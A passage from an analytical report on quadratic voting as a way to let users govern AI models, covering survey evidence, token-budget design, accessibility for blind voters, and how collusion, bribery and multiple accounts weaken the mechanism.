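The researchers compared these answers with what people did. Participants could promise part of the $100 they might win in a lottery to a campaign group on gun control or immigration. The researchers later learned they weren't allowed to make these donations and paid the winners in full, but participants didn't know that when they chose. Four months later, 1,569 people took a second survey. They could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and they could reduce a gift to another participant who had supported causes they might dislike.

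If a ballot or scale measures intensity well, people who give stronger answers should also act on them more. The table shows how much more behavior changed between the lowest and highest answers on quadratic ballots than on the rating scale, in standard deviations of the behavior. The ranges come from the published standard errors.

| Behavior | Quadratic ballot compared with rating scale | 95 percent confidence interval |
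|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | +0.59 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| Donation on immigration | +0.37 | 0.12 to 0.62 |
| Length of letter on the minimum wage | +0.03 | −0.44 to 0.50 |
| Length of letter on abortion | +0.68 | 0.27 to 1.09 |
| Cut to another participant's gift, in dollars | +0.46 | −0.21 to 1.13 |
| Cut to another participant's gift, as a proportion | +0.98 | 0.25 to 1.71 |

For gun control, 0.59 standard deviations is about $20. The quadratic ballot's advantage was smaller when the rating scale came with a question about personal importance, and was clear only for donations on gun control.

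Part of the difference may arise because the highest answer was harder to give on the quadratic ballot. On the rating scale, people only had to say that they favored a policy "a great deal." On the quadratic ballot, they had to cast at least seven votes, which used at least 49 of their 100 credits. The few people who did so were probably unusually committed, so comparing them with people at the opposite end of the scale shows a bigger difference in behavior. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the answers increased along with the useful information.

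*I can show what I really like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) also compared quadratic ballots with rating scales, on public policy and on a product's design. According to *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later article by several of the same researchers, the quadratic answers in that study matched people's behavior more closely, particularly when people had to set priorities with limited resources.

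The shape of quadratic answers is easy to overinterpret, as an earlier survey shows. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 3,200 registered US voters on ten policies. Some used a rating scale, some voted with 100 quadratic credits, and some did both. Opinions on equal pay for women bunched at the favorable end of the rating scale but looked much more like a bell curve on the quadratic ballot.

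The researchers call this effect "moderation," but the budget makes much of it inevitable. Someone who spends 100 credits equally on ten policies can cast only three whole votes on each, out of a possible ten. People who feel strongly about every policy can therefore look moderate because they don't have enough credits to show it.

### Do people with more at stake cast more votes?

In *Who cares?*, quadratic ballots reflected people's self-interest more clearly than a rating scale did, which is the most useful finding for minority protection. On the rating scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay, so the answers revealed little about who would benefit from it. On the quadratic ballot, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. Cavaillé and colleagues found a similar pattern for parental leave among people who had young children or planned to have a child.

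They also report similar results for views on affirmative action by race, on gun control by gun ownership, and on the minimum wage among people likely to benefit from it. Some of these groups are real minorities with an identifiable stake in the issue. If blind users behave the same way, they should put more votes on accessibility than other users do when it is listed with other features.

But the survey didn't determine which policies should pass. A group can cast more votes per person than everyone else and still lose because it is small. Participants in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey voted for or against the same ten policies, so a researcher could use the data to check how often this would have happened. They could add up the quadratic votes on each policy and compare the result with a simple count of supporters and opponents.

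### Is it the budget or the square root?

These surveys compare a quadratic ballot with a scale on which people can give every policy the highest rating. On the quadratic ballot, people have a limited budget of credits, and each further vote on a policy uses more credits than the last. Cavaillé and colleagues say they don't know which of these two features explains most of the difference in results, and they suggest testing a ballot on which every vote uses the same number of credits.

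Inclusive.AI made the comparison these surveys lack, between quadratic voting and weighted voting, where each extra vote takes the same number of tokens. It found little difference between the two. But its participants had only four options on one proposal. With ten unrelated questions, some people using weighted voting might put all their tokens on a single issue, and the two kinds of ballot could then differ more.

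Casella and Sanchez's results also suggest that having to choose among questions matters a great deal. Storable votes do not use square roots, but they still let minorities win and raised the average total. In the combined sample, quadratic voting produced minority wins almost twice as often as storable votes, but the extra wins mostly brought small gains. An organization that wanted a simple ballot could probably get much of the benefit by giving each user one ordinary vote per question and one bonus vote.

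### How much work is a quadratic ballot?

Most people can manage a short quadratic ballot. In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of people given a quadratic ballot finished, compared with 68 percent of those given a rating scale. Quadratic voters took 132 seconds to vote, about 30 seconds longer than the rating-scale group, and changed their answers five times on average, compared with once. They also watched a 90-second introduction.

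Cavaillé and colleagues found a larger difference in participation. Six percent of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1 percent in the other groups. The dropouts didn't differ noticeably in party, ideology or other recorded traits. But a small group could lose a vote if its members dropped out more often than other people. In the earlier example with two questions, 25 intense voters beat 75 mild ones by 250 votes to 237. If two of the 25 found the ballot too difficult and left, the remaining 23 would lose by 237 to 230.

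In a 2025 article, Cheng and colleagues looked more closely at what makes quadratic ballots difficult. They gave 40 people a quadratic survey on public spending with either 6 or 24 options. Half used a plain list, while the other half sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups before voting. Everyone watched an explanation and had to pass a quiz before starting.

Of the 40 participants, 39 said that working out their preferences was mentally demanding. Ten had trouble keeping track of their remaining credits. Five had passed the quiz but were still confused about how credits, votes and results were related. Some of Inclusive.AI's participants may have had the same trouble.

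People took under 3 minutes on average to complete a ballot with 6 options and almost 10 minutes with 24. Yet those with the long plain list reported less mental effort than those with the short one, 35 compared with 43 on a 100-point scale. With only ten people in each group, this difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that some people with a long list stopped trying to find the best answer. Half of those with the long plain list described settling for an answer that was good enough, compared with three in ten of those who had sorted the options first.

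Sorting changed how people worked but did not clearly reduce their effort. With 24 options, those who had sorted them spent about 7 seconds longer on each and jumped around the list much less. They also thought more about how the issues compared and less about the mechanics of voting.

Cheng and colleagues recommend quadratic surveys for short lists or for decisions important enough to justify the effort. But a minority is better protected when one budget covers several questions, which means more work for everyone. A company could ease this conflict by putting perhaps six important questions about its model on one ballot and publishing them in advance so that people have time to think.

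Organizers may also decide that the extra precision isn't worth it. The online forum LessWrong had used quadratic voting in its yearly review of posts. In *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, an organizer of the 2020 review leaned toward keeping a simpler system of seven buttons, which 175 people had already used to vote, because a separate quadratic ballot would add complexity.

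### Voting with a screen reader

The effort is probably greater for people who use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends its text to a braille display. Some of the blind participants in Inclusive.AI's image study may have used one to vote.

Cheng and colleagues designed their survey for people who can see it. Participants used a 32-inch monitor that showed all the options at once. In the version with sorting, they could drag options within the list, and they had to point at an option to bring up its voting menu. The researchers describe no test with blind users, so any effect on them is an inference.

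A sighted voter can glance at the remaining budget after every change, but someone using a screen reader may have to leave the option, find the budget, listen to it and then find the option again. Voters in Quarfoot and colleagues' study changed their answers five times on average, so a careful voter might have to repeat these steps several times. Comparing options is also harder because a screen reader presents them one after another.

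Inclusive.AI's ballot had only four options, which kept the task manageable. Blind participants in its quadratic groups placed more than 94 percent of their tokens on average, so most of them were evidently able to vote. But this doesn't show how long voting took them, or whether they could divide their tokens as precisely as they wanted.

On a longer ballot, the burden would fall mostly on people with several concerns. A blind user who cares about only one of 24 questions can put all 100 tokens on it and cast 10 votes, but one who cares about six has many more decisions to make. If that person gives up and spreads the tokens evenly over the whole ballot, each question gets only two votes.

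Better design could remove some of this work. For example, voters could type a number of votes for each option and immediately hear how many credits those votes use and how many remain. They could also hear their choices again in order of votes. Before using a quadratic ballot to protect disabled users, a company should check that those users can complete it about as easily as everyone else.

### What happened in Colorado and Brisbane?

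Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which spending bills should have priority, according to *quadratic voting*, a page by Gitcoin, an organization with its own voting software. Each legislator received the same number of credits and voted anonymously. Cheng and colleagues report that there were 107 bills in 2019.

These legislators had many bills to vote on, and the stakes were high because the bills were competing for limited state money. Gitcoin says the method helped show how strongly legislators felt. But only Democrats voted, so the vote couldn't protect Republicans, the minority in the chamber. It may have helped some smaller group of Democrats, but finding out would require comparing the result with an ordinary vote by the same legislators.

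In January 2024, a court ruled that the anonymous voting conflicted with Colorado's open meetings law. Such a law could also affect a public body setting rules for AI in this way, though it may not apply to a private company that asks its users to vote.

*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* by Bassetti, Chen and Dias describes a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, that tested whether quadratic ballots change what decision-makers do. The researchers surveyed residents on ten local issues, using quadratic ballots in some suburbs and rating scales in others. They sent summaries to city councilors, then recorded how the councilors voted.

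Councilors tended to vote for what residents preferred, and the type of survey made no detectable difference. When residents' support rose from the lowest to the highest possible score, councilors' support rose by 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with quadratic reports and by 0.71 with ratings. Bassetti and colleagues find it encouraging that quadratic ballots did not harm decisions. But the pilot had only about 25 councilors, so it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. It also measured whether councilors followed residents' overall preferences, not whether they gave more weight to a minority that cared strongly.

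The residents answered several questions, but their answers were only advice. Users' answers are also only advice when an AI company consults them without promising to follow the result. Even if a quadratic ballot shows that blind users care intensely about a feature, the company can still choose what most users prefer.

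## How does the design of the token budget change who prevails?

Whoever designs the token budget can sometimes decide which side wins before anyone votes. The design includes how many tokens each person gets, whether people can save them, how many questions the tokens have to cover, and how many similar options appear on the ballot. Quadratic voting reduces the effect of unequal budgets, but this also makes it harder to help a small group by giving its members extra tokens.

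### Twenty people against eighty

Sharma and colleagues represent early adopters' influence with a 20/80 distribution. This follows the Pareto distribution, in which a small part of a population holds most of a resource.

Suppose 100 voters share 10,000 tokens. Twenty early adopters hold 400 each, and the other 80 voters hold 25 each. If the early adopters all back one option and everyone else backs another, the votes are:

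| Rule | Early adopters | Everyone else | Early adopters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Weighted voting | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Quadratic voting | 20 × √400 = 400 | 80 × √25 = 400 | 50% |

Quadratic voting cuts each early adopter's advantage from 16 times to 4 times. But the 20 early adopters together still have as much voting power as the other 80 people, and they win if one of the 80 doesn't vote.

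The tie follows from a general formula. If a group makes up a fraction f of the voters and holds a fraction s of the tokens, its quadratic votes are proportional to √(f × s), and everyone else's are proportional to √((1 − f) × (1 − s)). The two sides tie whenever f and s add up to 1, so 10 percent of voters with 90 percent of the tokens would also tie with the rest.

In small groups, rounding can break the tie. In the image study, 19 blind participants used quadratic voting with the 20/80 distribution. If four of them held exactly four fifths of the tokens and all agreed, they could have outvoted the other 15 by about 3 percent.

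### Token concentration in working DAOs

Unequal token holdings are normal in DAOs, where a lot of money can be at stake. According to *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), DAO treasuries together hold more than $22 billion. In *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues warn that wealthier members can dominate decisions when votes depend on token holdings.

Quadratic voting best limits the power of a few very large holders. If one voter in 100 holds 90 percent of the tokens, that voter has 90 percent of the voting power under weighted voting but only 23 percent under quadratic voting. This assumes that nobody splits tokens across accounts.

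An AI company that wants its users to vote could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same budget of non-transferable tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that mainstream AI developers have not yet really adopted decentralized governance, so such a company would probably be starting from scratch.

### When the affected people have few tokens

In the earlier example with two questions, 30 people who cared only about the first won it by 300 votes to 221, because the other 70 spent nine-tenths of their tokens on the second. If the same 10,000 tokens follow the 20/80 distribution and all 30 are among the voters with 25 tokens, they cast 150 votes on the first question. The other 70, who include the 20 early adopters, still spend a tenth of their tokens on it but cast about 206 votes and win.

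If the 20 early adopters belong to the affected minority instead, the minority wins without a second question, because its 30 members cast 450 votes against 350 from everyone else.

In their first report on the image study, Sharma and colleagues write that people with disabilities are often among the earliest adopters of AI but also among the people most at risk from it. An early adopter could be a blind person who relies on automatic image descriptions or an engineer who likes new gadgets. Giving early adopters extra tokens would help some affected people but miss those who couldn't afford the product or couldn't use it because it was inaccessible.

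### Extra tokens for affected groups

A more direct approach is to give extra tokens to the people a decision affects most. The first report on the image study suggests giving underrepresented groups specific voting power "depending on the nature of the proposal," and uses the Be My Eyes case as its example.

The number of extra tokens such a group would need depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose 100 people vote on a single yes-or-no question, everyone spends all their tokens, and the affected group disagrees with everyone else. To win, each member of the group needs more than this many times the ordinary budget:

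| Size of affected group | Weighted voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 9 | 81 |

The quadratic figures are the squares of the weighted figures. Quadratic voting limits the influence of extra tokens in the same way whether a blind user or a rich investor holds them.

If ten people each received 81 times the ordinary budget, they would hold 90 percent of all the tokens. A company that did this would have practically decided the result already, and announcing the decision without a vote would be more honest.

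Extra tokens are more useful when the budget also covers other questions. If the other 90 voters care three times as much about a second question and spend a tenth of their tokens on the first, the ten need just over 8 times the ordinary budget to outvote them. But the company should restrict the extra tokens to the question that affects the group. Otherwise, blind users could use tokens meant for a vote on image descriptions to decide how the model discusses politics, where they have no special stake.

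### Who would decide which groups qualify?

Sharma and colleagues don't explain who would choose the groups that get extra tokens. The company knows its product best, but it could favor groups that tend to agree with it. If all users voted on who qualifies, the majority would control the decision, even though the extra tokens are supposed to limit its power.

In the video study, the team suggests having a rotating "governance jury" of randomly chosen participants make decisions. Such a jury could also decide which groups receive extra tokens. The jury would be harder to manipulate if it had to choose the groups before anyone knew how they planned to vote.

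People would then have to show that they belong to a group. If the company takes their word for it, anyone who wants more tokens can claim to be blind. If it demands medical proof, people have to hand over private information to vote, and some would rather not vote.

The best justification for extra tokens is that they can reflect differences in stakes that equal budgets hide. But someone has to estimate how much each group has at stake before the vote, and advocates of quadratic voting hoped to learn that from the ballots.

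Members of a group may also disagree about what they want. The blind participants in the image study were almost evenly divided between tracking preferences and adding flags or tags. In a mixed electorate, giving them extra tokens would have strengthened both options about equally.

### Saving tokens for later

A company that holds regular rounds of voting could let users carry over their unspent tokens. If everyone receives 100 tokens per round, someone who sits out 15 rounds has 1,600 tokens in the sixteenth and can cast 40 votes on a single option, while someone who spent all their tokens in every earlier round can cast only 10.

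Saving up several budgets has the same effect as receiving extra tokens, so the figures in the table above apply here too. Under quadratic voting, a group of 30 would need six budgets each to defeat 70 people who hadn't saved, and a group of ten would need 82 each to defeat 90. If the majority saved its tokens too, the minority would gain nothing.

Carry-over also favors people who have been voting for a long time. Someone who lost their sight last month would have saved no tokens for accessibility, while a long-time user could spend years of savings on a minor complaint. An expiry date, perhaps a year after issue, would limit this advantage.

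Ballandies and colleagues describe an alternative called conviction voting, in which a vote gains weight the longer it stays on a proposal. The proposal passes once its support reaches a threshold, so a minority with consistent interests can build support gradually. Conviction voting would suit a long-standing accessibility problem better than an update that suddenly stops people from doing their jobs.

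### How many questions should share a budget?

Putting more questions on one ballot also helps a minority that cares about only one of them. Suppose the other voters care equally about every question and disagree enough to spend tokens on all of them. With k questions, each of these voters spends only 1/k of their tokens on the one that matters to the minority, so the quadratic column in the table also gives the number of questions the minority needs on the ballot to win. Thirty people out of 100 would need 6 questions, 20 would need 17, and 10 would need 82.

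An 82-question ballot is hardly realistic, since people in Cheng and colleagues' study took almost ten minutes to complete a ballot with 24 options. A budget shared across questions can protect a fairly large minority, but a small minority also needs either extra tokens or a majority that cares much more about the other questions.

Shared budgets can help special interests too. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) warns that "distraction politics" could draw voting power away from subtle but important issues toward sensational ones. Suppose 60 users oppose letting a model store their preferences, and 15 people who would profit from the data support it. In a vote on this question alone, the 60 would win by 600 to 150. The company then adds a question about whether the model may imitate celebrities' voices. If each of the 60 spends 95 tokens on the new question, together they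 can cast only 134 votes on data storage, and they lose.

The same work proposes letting voters divide their tokens among broad topics, such as healthcare and the environment, before dividing them among individual questions. A voter who gives healthcare four times as many tokens as the environment has twice as much voting power on healthcare, because the square root of 4 is 2. If an AI company used this system, tokens assigned to accessibility would not go to a sensational question about politics unless users moved them.

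Who prevails also depends on who can put questions on the ballot. After the image study, the team planned to let users write proposals in later versions, with help from an AI model. Other users would give informal feedback before the final vote. Minorities could then raise problems that the company prefers to ignore. But if a proposal needed majority support at the feedback stage, the majority could block it before anyone spent a token. Requiring a small, fixed number of supporters instead would avoid this.

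### A formal model of fixed budgets

In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) give what they call the first formal definition of such a system. Each voter receives B credits and casts a whole number of votes for or against any of the options, as long as the squares of these numbers add up to no more than B. The option with the highest total wins, and a random draw settles ties. The model assumes that everyone knows how much each option is worth to every voter. The "issues" in the title are competing options in a single election, so the model is closer to Inclusive.AI's ballot than to a series of separate questions.

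The researchers prove that an option can lose even if most voters prefer it, and they conclude that quadratic voting is safe from the "tyranny of the majority." In their example, two voters cast 1 vote each for one option, and a third wins by casting 3 votes for another. But 3 votes take 9 credits, and with the same budget the other two could have cast 3 votes each and won 6 to 3. The proof shows that a minority can win if the majority holds back, but voters in the model have no reason to hold back because credits have no other use.

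Letting users vote against an option, which Inclusive.AI didn't allow, could do more for a minority. Suppose 20 out of 100 users would suffer if option D won and don't mind which other option wins. Of the other 80, 38 put all their tokens on D, 22 on A and 20 on B. If the 20 can only vote for options and spread their tokens evenly over A, B and C, D beats A by 380 votes to about 335. If they can vote against D, its total falls to 180 and A wins with 220. The 20 could also have defeated D by all backing A, but they would have had to agree to do so or guess that A was D's strongest rival.

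Counting only whole votes can hurt people with small budgets. With 400 tokens, a voter can cast 10 votes for each of four options, or 40 in total. A voter with 25 tokens could cast 2.5 votes for each option, or 10 in total, if fractions were allowed. With whole votes, that voter can cast only 9, because 10 would take at least 26 tokens. The first voter then has about 4.4 times as many votes as the second, instead of 4 times as many.

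If voters can cast fractional votes, the size of the budget doesn't affect which option wins, as long as everyone's budget changes in the same proportion. Multiplying all budgets by 100 multiplies every option's votes by 10. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that a budget much larger than the number of options would encourage extreme ballots, but they offer no proof. If votes must be whole numbers, a larger budget allows greater differences between options but also lets people express their preferences more precisely.

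### Two ways to personalize a picture

Similar options on a ballot can divide their supporters. In the image study, "use additional user information" and "track and apply user preferences" were both ways of adapting pictures to the user. Together, they received an average of between 48 and 66 percent of the tokens in every group.

Among blind participants with weighted voting and equal budgets, flags or tags won with an average of 41 percent of the tokens, while tracking received 36 percent and additional information 18 percent. If the last two had been combined into a single personalization option that received all their tokens, it would have won by 54 to 41. It might have received fewer, because some people may have wanted only one of the two, but different ballot wording could plausibly have changed the winner.

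The counting rule affects how much damage a split does. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters want personalization and like both versions equally, while 40 want flags. Everyone has 100 tokens, and the 60 divide theirs evenly (or, with single votes, half choose each version):

| Rule | Each personalization option | Flags | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 30 | 40 | Flags |
| Weighted voting | 3,000 | 4,000 | Flags |
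| Quadratic voting | 424 | 400 | Personalization |
| Square root of the whole budget | 300 | 400 | Flags |

Under quadratic voting, halving the tokens on an option reduces its votes by only 29 percent. The personalization supporters can therefore split their tokens between two versions and still win. If there were a third version, each would get 346 votes and flags would win.

The last row of the table uses the cruder rule, which takes the square root of a voter's whole budget. Ballandies and colleagues call this square-root voting, but *Universally Composable On-Chain Quadratic Voting for Liquid Democracy* calls it quadratic voting. The two rules can produce different winners, so an organization that adopts "quadratic voting" needs to know which one its software applies.

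Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner under quadratic voting, even with a fixed budget. They assume that voters leave their votes for the other options unchanged. A voter who has already spent the whole budget can't do that, because voting for the copy means taking tokens from another option. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out vote splitting on a ballot like Inclusive.AI's.

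### When voters aren't sure which option is best

In the examples so far, voters have known which option they wanted. But sometimes voters agree on a goal and don't know which option would achieve it. For instance, users may all want accurate debate summaries but be unsure which change to the model would produce them.

*Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) compares quadratic voting with linear voting, in which every extra vote takes the same number of tokens. It finds that quadratic voting combines preferences best when voters have complete information, but can do worse than linear voting when they don't. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote takes more tokens than the last, which can discourage better-informed people from casting enough votes to convey what they know. The best rule depends on how stakes and knowledge are distributed among voters.

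A similar problem can arise with token budgets. Suppose one expert is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and four other voters are each right 60 percent of the time, all independently. The expert spends 100 tokens, while the others, who are less sure, spend 20 each. If all four disagree with the expert, the expert wins 100 to 80 under weighted voting but loses 10 to about 18 under quadratic voting. The expert is right in 64 percent of such cases.

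The four could avoid this mistake by spending no more than 6 tokens each, and they have a reason to do so because they want the right answer as much as the expert does. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) analyzes a related case where voters choose between two alternatives and can leave part of their vote unused. If voters can work out how reliable their information is, and the paper's other assumptions hold, they maximize the chance of a correct decision by basing how much of their vote they use on what they know. Unspent tokens on a factual question can therefore be a sign of good judgment, and carry-over would give poorly informed voters another reason to save them.

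Unequal budgets can also make a group's decisions less accurate. Tsoukalas and Falk (2019), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, find that weighting votes by token holdings generally discourages truthful voting. In their model, accuracy also falls as truthful voters' holdings become more unequal.

Unequal token budgets make the group less accurate even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose each of 100 voters is independently right 60 percent of the time and spends every token on the answer they believe. With equal budgets, the group is right about 98 percent of the time. With the 20/80 distribution, it is right about 95 percent of the time under quadratic voting and 87 percent under weighted voting, because a few people's mistakes count for more.

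However, extra tokens could improve accuracy if they went to people who knew more about the question. Blind users, for example, can judge better than most people whether an image description is useful. That is a reason to give them more weight on that question, even if they have no more at stake than anyone else.

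## How does collusion weaken quadratic voting?

Under quadratic voting, each extra vote a person casts for an option takes more tokens than the last, so a group can get more votes from the same tokens by spreading them over more people. Voters can do this by trading votes, a briber by paying others, and a cheat by using several accounts. Neither Inclusive.AI experiment tested how much damage this would do.

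### Why a rising price rewards coordination

A voter's tenth vote on a question takes 19 tokens, while someone else's first vote takes only 1. So a voter has reason to find someone who cares about a different question and offer a swap, in which each uses a few tokens to vote for what the other wants.

Suppose n partners have 100 tokens each. Each has a different favorite question, and none of them minds how the others' questions turn out.

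1. Voting alone, each partner puts all 100 tokens on their favorite and casts √100, or 10 votes.
2. If they trade, each partner puts 100/n tokens on each of the n questions. That buys √(100/n), or 10/√n, votes on each.
3. Every favorite now gets votes from all n partners, which makes n × 10/√n, or 10√n.

| Partners | Tokens each partner puts on each question | Votes for each favorite, quadratic voting | Votes for each favorite, weighted voting |
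|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 30 | 100 |
| 25 | 4 | 50 | 100 |

Four partners double their votes without spending an extra token. Under weighted voting the trade gains them nothing, because a vote takes one token whoever casts it. (Ordinary voting isn't immune, though. If everyone has one vote per question, four partners who lend one another their votes get 4 votes on each favorite instead of 1.)

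Every partner in the trade has a reason to cheat. If three of the four keep the agreement and the fourth puts all 100 tokens on their own favorite, that favorite gets 15 + 10 = 25 votes, and the other three favorites get 15 each. A partner gains by cheating whatever the others do, so the deal may well fail if the partners can't check one another's ballots.

### Trading, bribery and extra accounts

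A briber pays for votes instead of returning a favor. Quadratic voting makes bribery cheap on a ballot with many questions, because a voter can sell a few votes and lose little influence elsewhere. Someone who moves 4 of their 100 tokens to the briber's question casts 2 votes there and still has 9.8 of their original 10 votes on their favorite. Fifty such voters give the briber 100 votes, as many as ten people could cast with their whole budgets. Under weighted voting, the same 200 tokens would give the briber only as many votes as two people could cast.

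A voter can gain extra votes without partners by splitting tokens across several accounts. A person with 400 tokens in one account can cast 20 votes. The same tokens split across 16 accounts of 25 give 5 votes per account, or 80 in total. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It would restore an early adopter's full 16-fold advantage over ordinary voters in the 20/80 distribution.

With one token in each of 400 accounts, the person would cast 400 votes, the same number as under weighted voting. Low turnout makes this worse in DAOs. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), voters typically use only about 5 percent of circulating governance tokens. Someone who held slightly more than that and split it across enough accounts could outvote all the usual voters together.

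The damage depends on where the tokens come from. If a platform gives every new account its own 100 tokens, 16 accounts have 1,600 tokens, which can buy 160 votes. That is 16 times one person's share, as it would be under weighted voting or one person, one vote. Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable only when people can divide tokens they already hold.

### What a vote on one proposal allows

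Inclusive.AI's participants voted on a single proposal, which rules out most vote trading. If four people with four different favorite options spread their tokens evenly, every option gets 20 votes instead of 10 and they remain tied. A weaker form of trading is still possible. If one person prefers A, another prefers B, and both want to avoid D, each can put 50 tokens on A and 50 on B, which gives both options about 14 votes instead of 10. They could also promise favors in a later vote, if there is one.

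People who already agree gain nothing by colluding on a single proposal if they have equal budgets. With 100 tokens each, they cast 10 votes each whether or not they collude. But if their budgets are unequal, they can gain votes by sharing tokens. An early adopter with 400 tokens and an ordinary voter with 25 cast 25 votes between them, and would cast about 29 if they could split the tokens equally. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* warns that large voting blocs can avoid the quadratic "tax" on big holdings this way, so the rule may end up concentrating power.

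Bribery and extra accounts can work even when a vote has only one question. Selling a few votes hurts the seller more in that case, because the votes go to a direct rival of the seller's favorite option. But a voter who doesn't care about the result would lose nothing by selling the whole budget.

### How many colluders does it take?

When people pay for votes with money, even voters who agree can gain from colluding. In the earlier example, 30 people with $50 each at stake defeated 70 people with $10 each, by 15 votes to 7. Suppose ten of the 70 collude. Each of them counts the benefit to all ten, $100 instead of $10, so buys 1 vote instead of a tenth of a vote. Their side gets 16 votes and wins, although it has less than half as much at stake as the other side.

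Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, derives the general rule that a group of M colluders buys M times as many votes, for a given total stake, as its members would separately. Using figures based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, he estimates that 3 to 7 of the most strongly motivated voters would be enough to do real harm if nobody suspects anything and all members keep to the agreement.

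Two things make collusion harder. Members of a colluding group can save money by buying fewer votes than they promised, and once Weyl allows for this, the group needs nearly 100 people. The rest of the public may also expect collusion. That makes a close result seem more likely, so other voters buy more votes and the colluders have to compete with them. It would then take about 1,000 colluders to make the results much worse. Weyl thinks the authorities would probably notice a conspiracy of that size.

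He applies the same reasoning to one person posing as many. One or two dozen false identities could make a difference in California if nobody expected them, but it would take hundreds of thousands if voters partly anticipated the fraud.

Weyl presents these as approximations that he hasn't fully proved, though he is at least 90 percent confident in them. The larger numbers also depend on a few people caring enormously more than the rest. If there is a firm limit on how much anyone cares, a handful of unsuspected colluders can be enough even in a huge electorate.

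The results transfer poorly to token budgets. Voters who expect collusion can buy more votes only if they have tokens left. Most will already have spent all of theirs if the ballot has a single question, and on a longer ballot they can defend one question only by taking tokens from another. A comparison with millions of Californians also gives little reason to expect a group of 20 to withstand collusion.

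### Is it cheaper to bribe quadratic voters?

Tamai and Kasahara (2024), in *DAO voting mechanism resistant to whale and collusion problems*, find that quadratic voting is less resistant to bribery than linear (weighted) voting. In their model, a briber wants a majority for a proposal that would harm the DAO. The briber has to compensate voters who accept for the harm to their own tokens, so each bribe is proportional to the voter's holdings.

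Their example has four voters with 1, 1, 4 and 9 tokens:

- **Linear voting:** there are 15 votes, so the briber needs 8. The cheapest way to get them is to bribe the voter with 9 tokens.
- **Quadratic voting:** the voters cast 1, 1, 2 and 3 votes, so the briber needs 4 out of 7. The first three voters provide exactly 4 and hold only 6 tokens between them.

The bribes therefore cost a third less under quadratic voting. Small holders cast more votes per token than large holders do, so their votes are cheaper to buy. Tamai and Kasahara also ran simulations with 10 to 100 voters and randomly assigned holdings, and bribery again cost less under quadratic voting.

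The 20/80 distribution would make the difference larger. Among 100 voters with budgets of 400 or 25 tokens, a briber needs to win over people holding at least 5,025 tokens under linear voting, but only 2,325 under quadratic voting. However, the briber has to approach 78 people under quadratic voting, compared with 21 or fewer under linear voting. Each extra person might report the bribe, so quadratic voting could be riskier to corrupt even though it is cheaper. The model doesn't include this risk, only a tiny transaction fee per person.

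When everyone holds the same number of tokens, the briber has to win over the same majority under both rules. Equal budgets would therefore remove the disadvantage that Tamai and Kasahara found, at least on a single question.

*DAO Decentralization* (2023) also concludes that quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper, depending on whether voters would charge the same price under both rules. The paper describes a prototype "Dark DAO," software that keeps bribery inexpensive and addresses one of the main obstacles to vote buying, distrust between buyer and seller, by ensuring that both honor the deal.

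### Organized and scattered minorities

Collusion can help a strongly affected minority. Suppose a ballot has ten questions and 100 voters. Four groups of ten people each care about only one question, for example blind users about image descriptions and deaf users about captions. The other 60 voters oppose all four groups, and they disagree enough about the remaining six questions to spread their tokens evenly over all ten. They cast about 190 votes on each question, so each group loses with its 100 votes. If the four groups trade votes, each of their 40 members casts 5 votes on each of the four questions, and the groups win all four by 200 votes to about 190.

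The same method can defeat an unorganized minority. Suppose 30 strangers each put all their tokens on an accessibility question, for a total of 300 votes. Ten opponents acting alone would cast only 100 votes. But if they trade votes with 90 people who care about nine other questions, ten people for each, the 100 partners cast about 316 votes against the 30 users and win.

*Collusion In Quadratic Voting* treats this kind of coordination as a bigger worry than the power of whoever sets the agenda. Whether it helps or harms a minority depends on who can organize. The blind users of Be My Eyes protested together, so they might also be able to trade votes. People whom a model unfairly rejects for jobs may not know that others have the same problem, while the companies that benefit from the model probably know one another well.

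An open alliance gets 20 votes instead of 10, just as a secret one does, so the counting rule favors people with allies either way. Some people would object to calling all vote trading collusion. In *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points to the Teamsters union's alliance with the civil rights movement, which was open and not meant to deceive anyone. That is a good reason not to condemn vote trading as cheating.

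### What the Inclusive.AI team said about manipulation

In their first report on the image study, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to suppress a "black market for vote trading" under quadratic voting, because voters have an incentive to create one. They also warn that bots and people with multiple accounts could sway a decision. But they didn't offer any participant a bribe, plant false accounts or assign any group to trade votes, so the results don't show how well either counting rule withstands manipulation.

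Participants signed up with only an email address, which does little to prevent duplicate accounts. Someone with 16 accounts would still have had trouble using them together, because random assignment would have scattered them across the four groups. There was also little to gain from rigging the vote, since no company had promised to follow it. People would have much more reason to rig a binding vote on a popular AI model.

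The team suggests avoiding the black market by having language models simulate the voters, so that the organizers can enforce a ban on trading. This works for simulated voters because an operator can run each one separately, with no means of contacting the others, which nobody can do with human voters.

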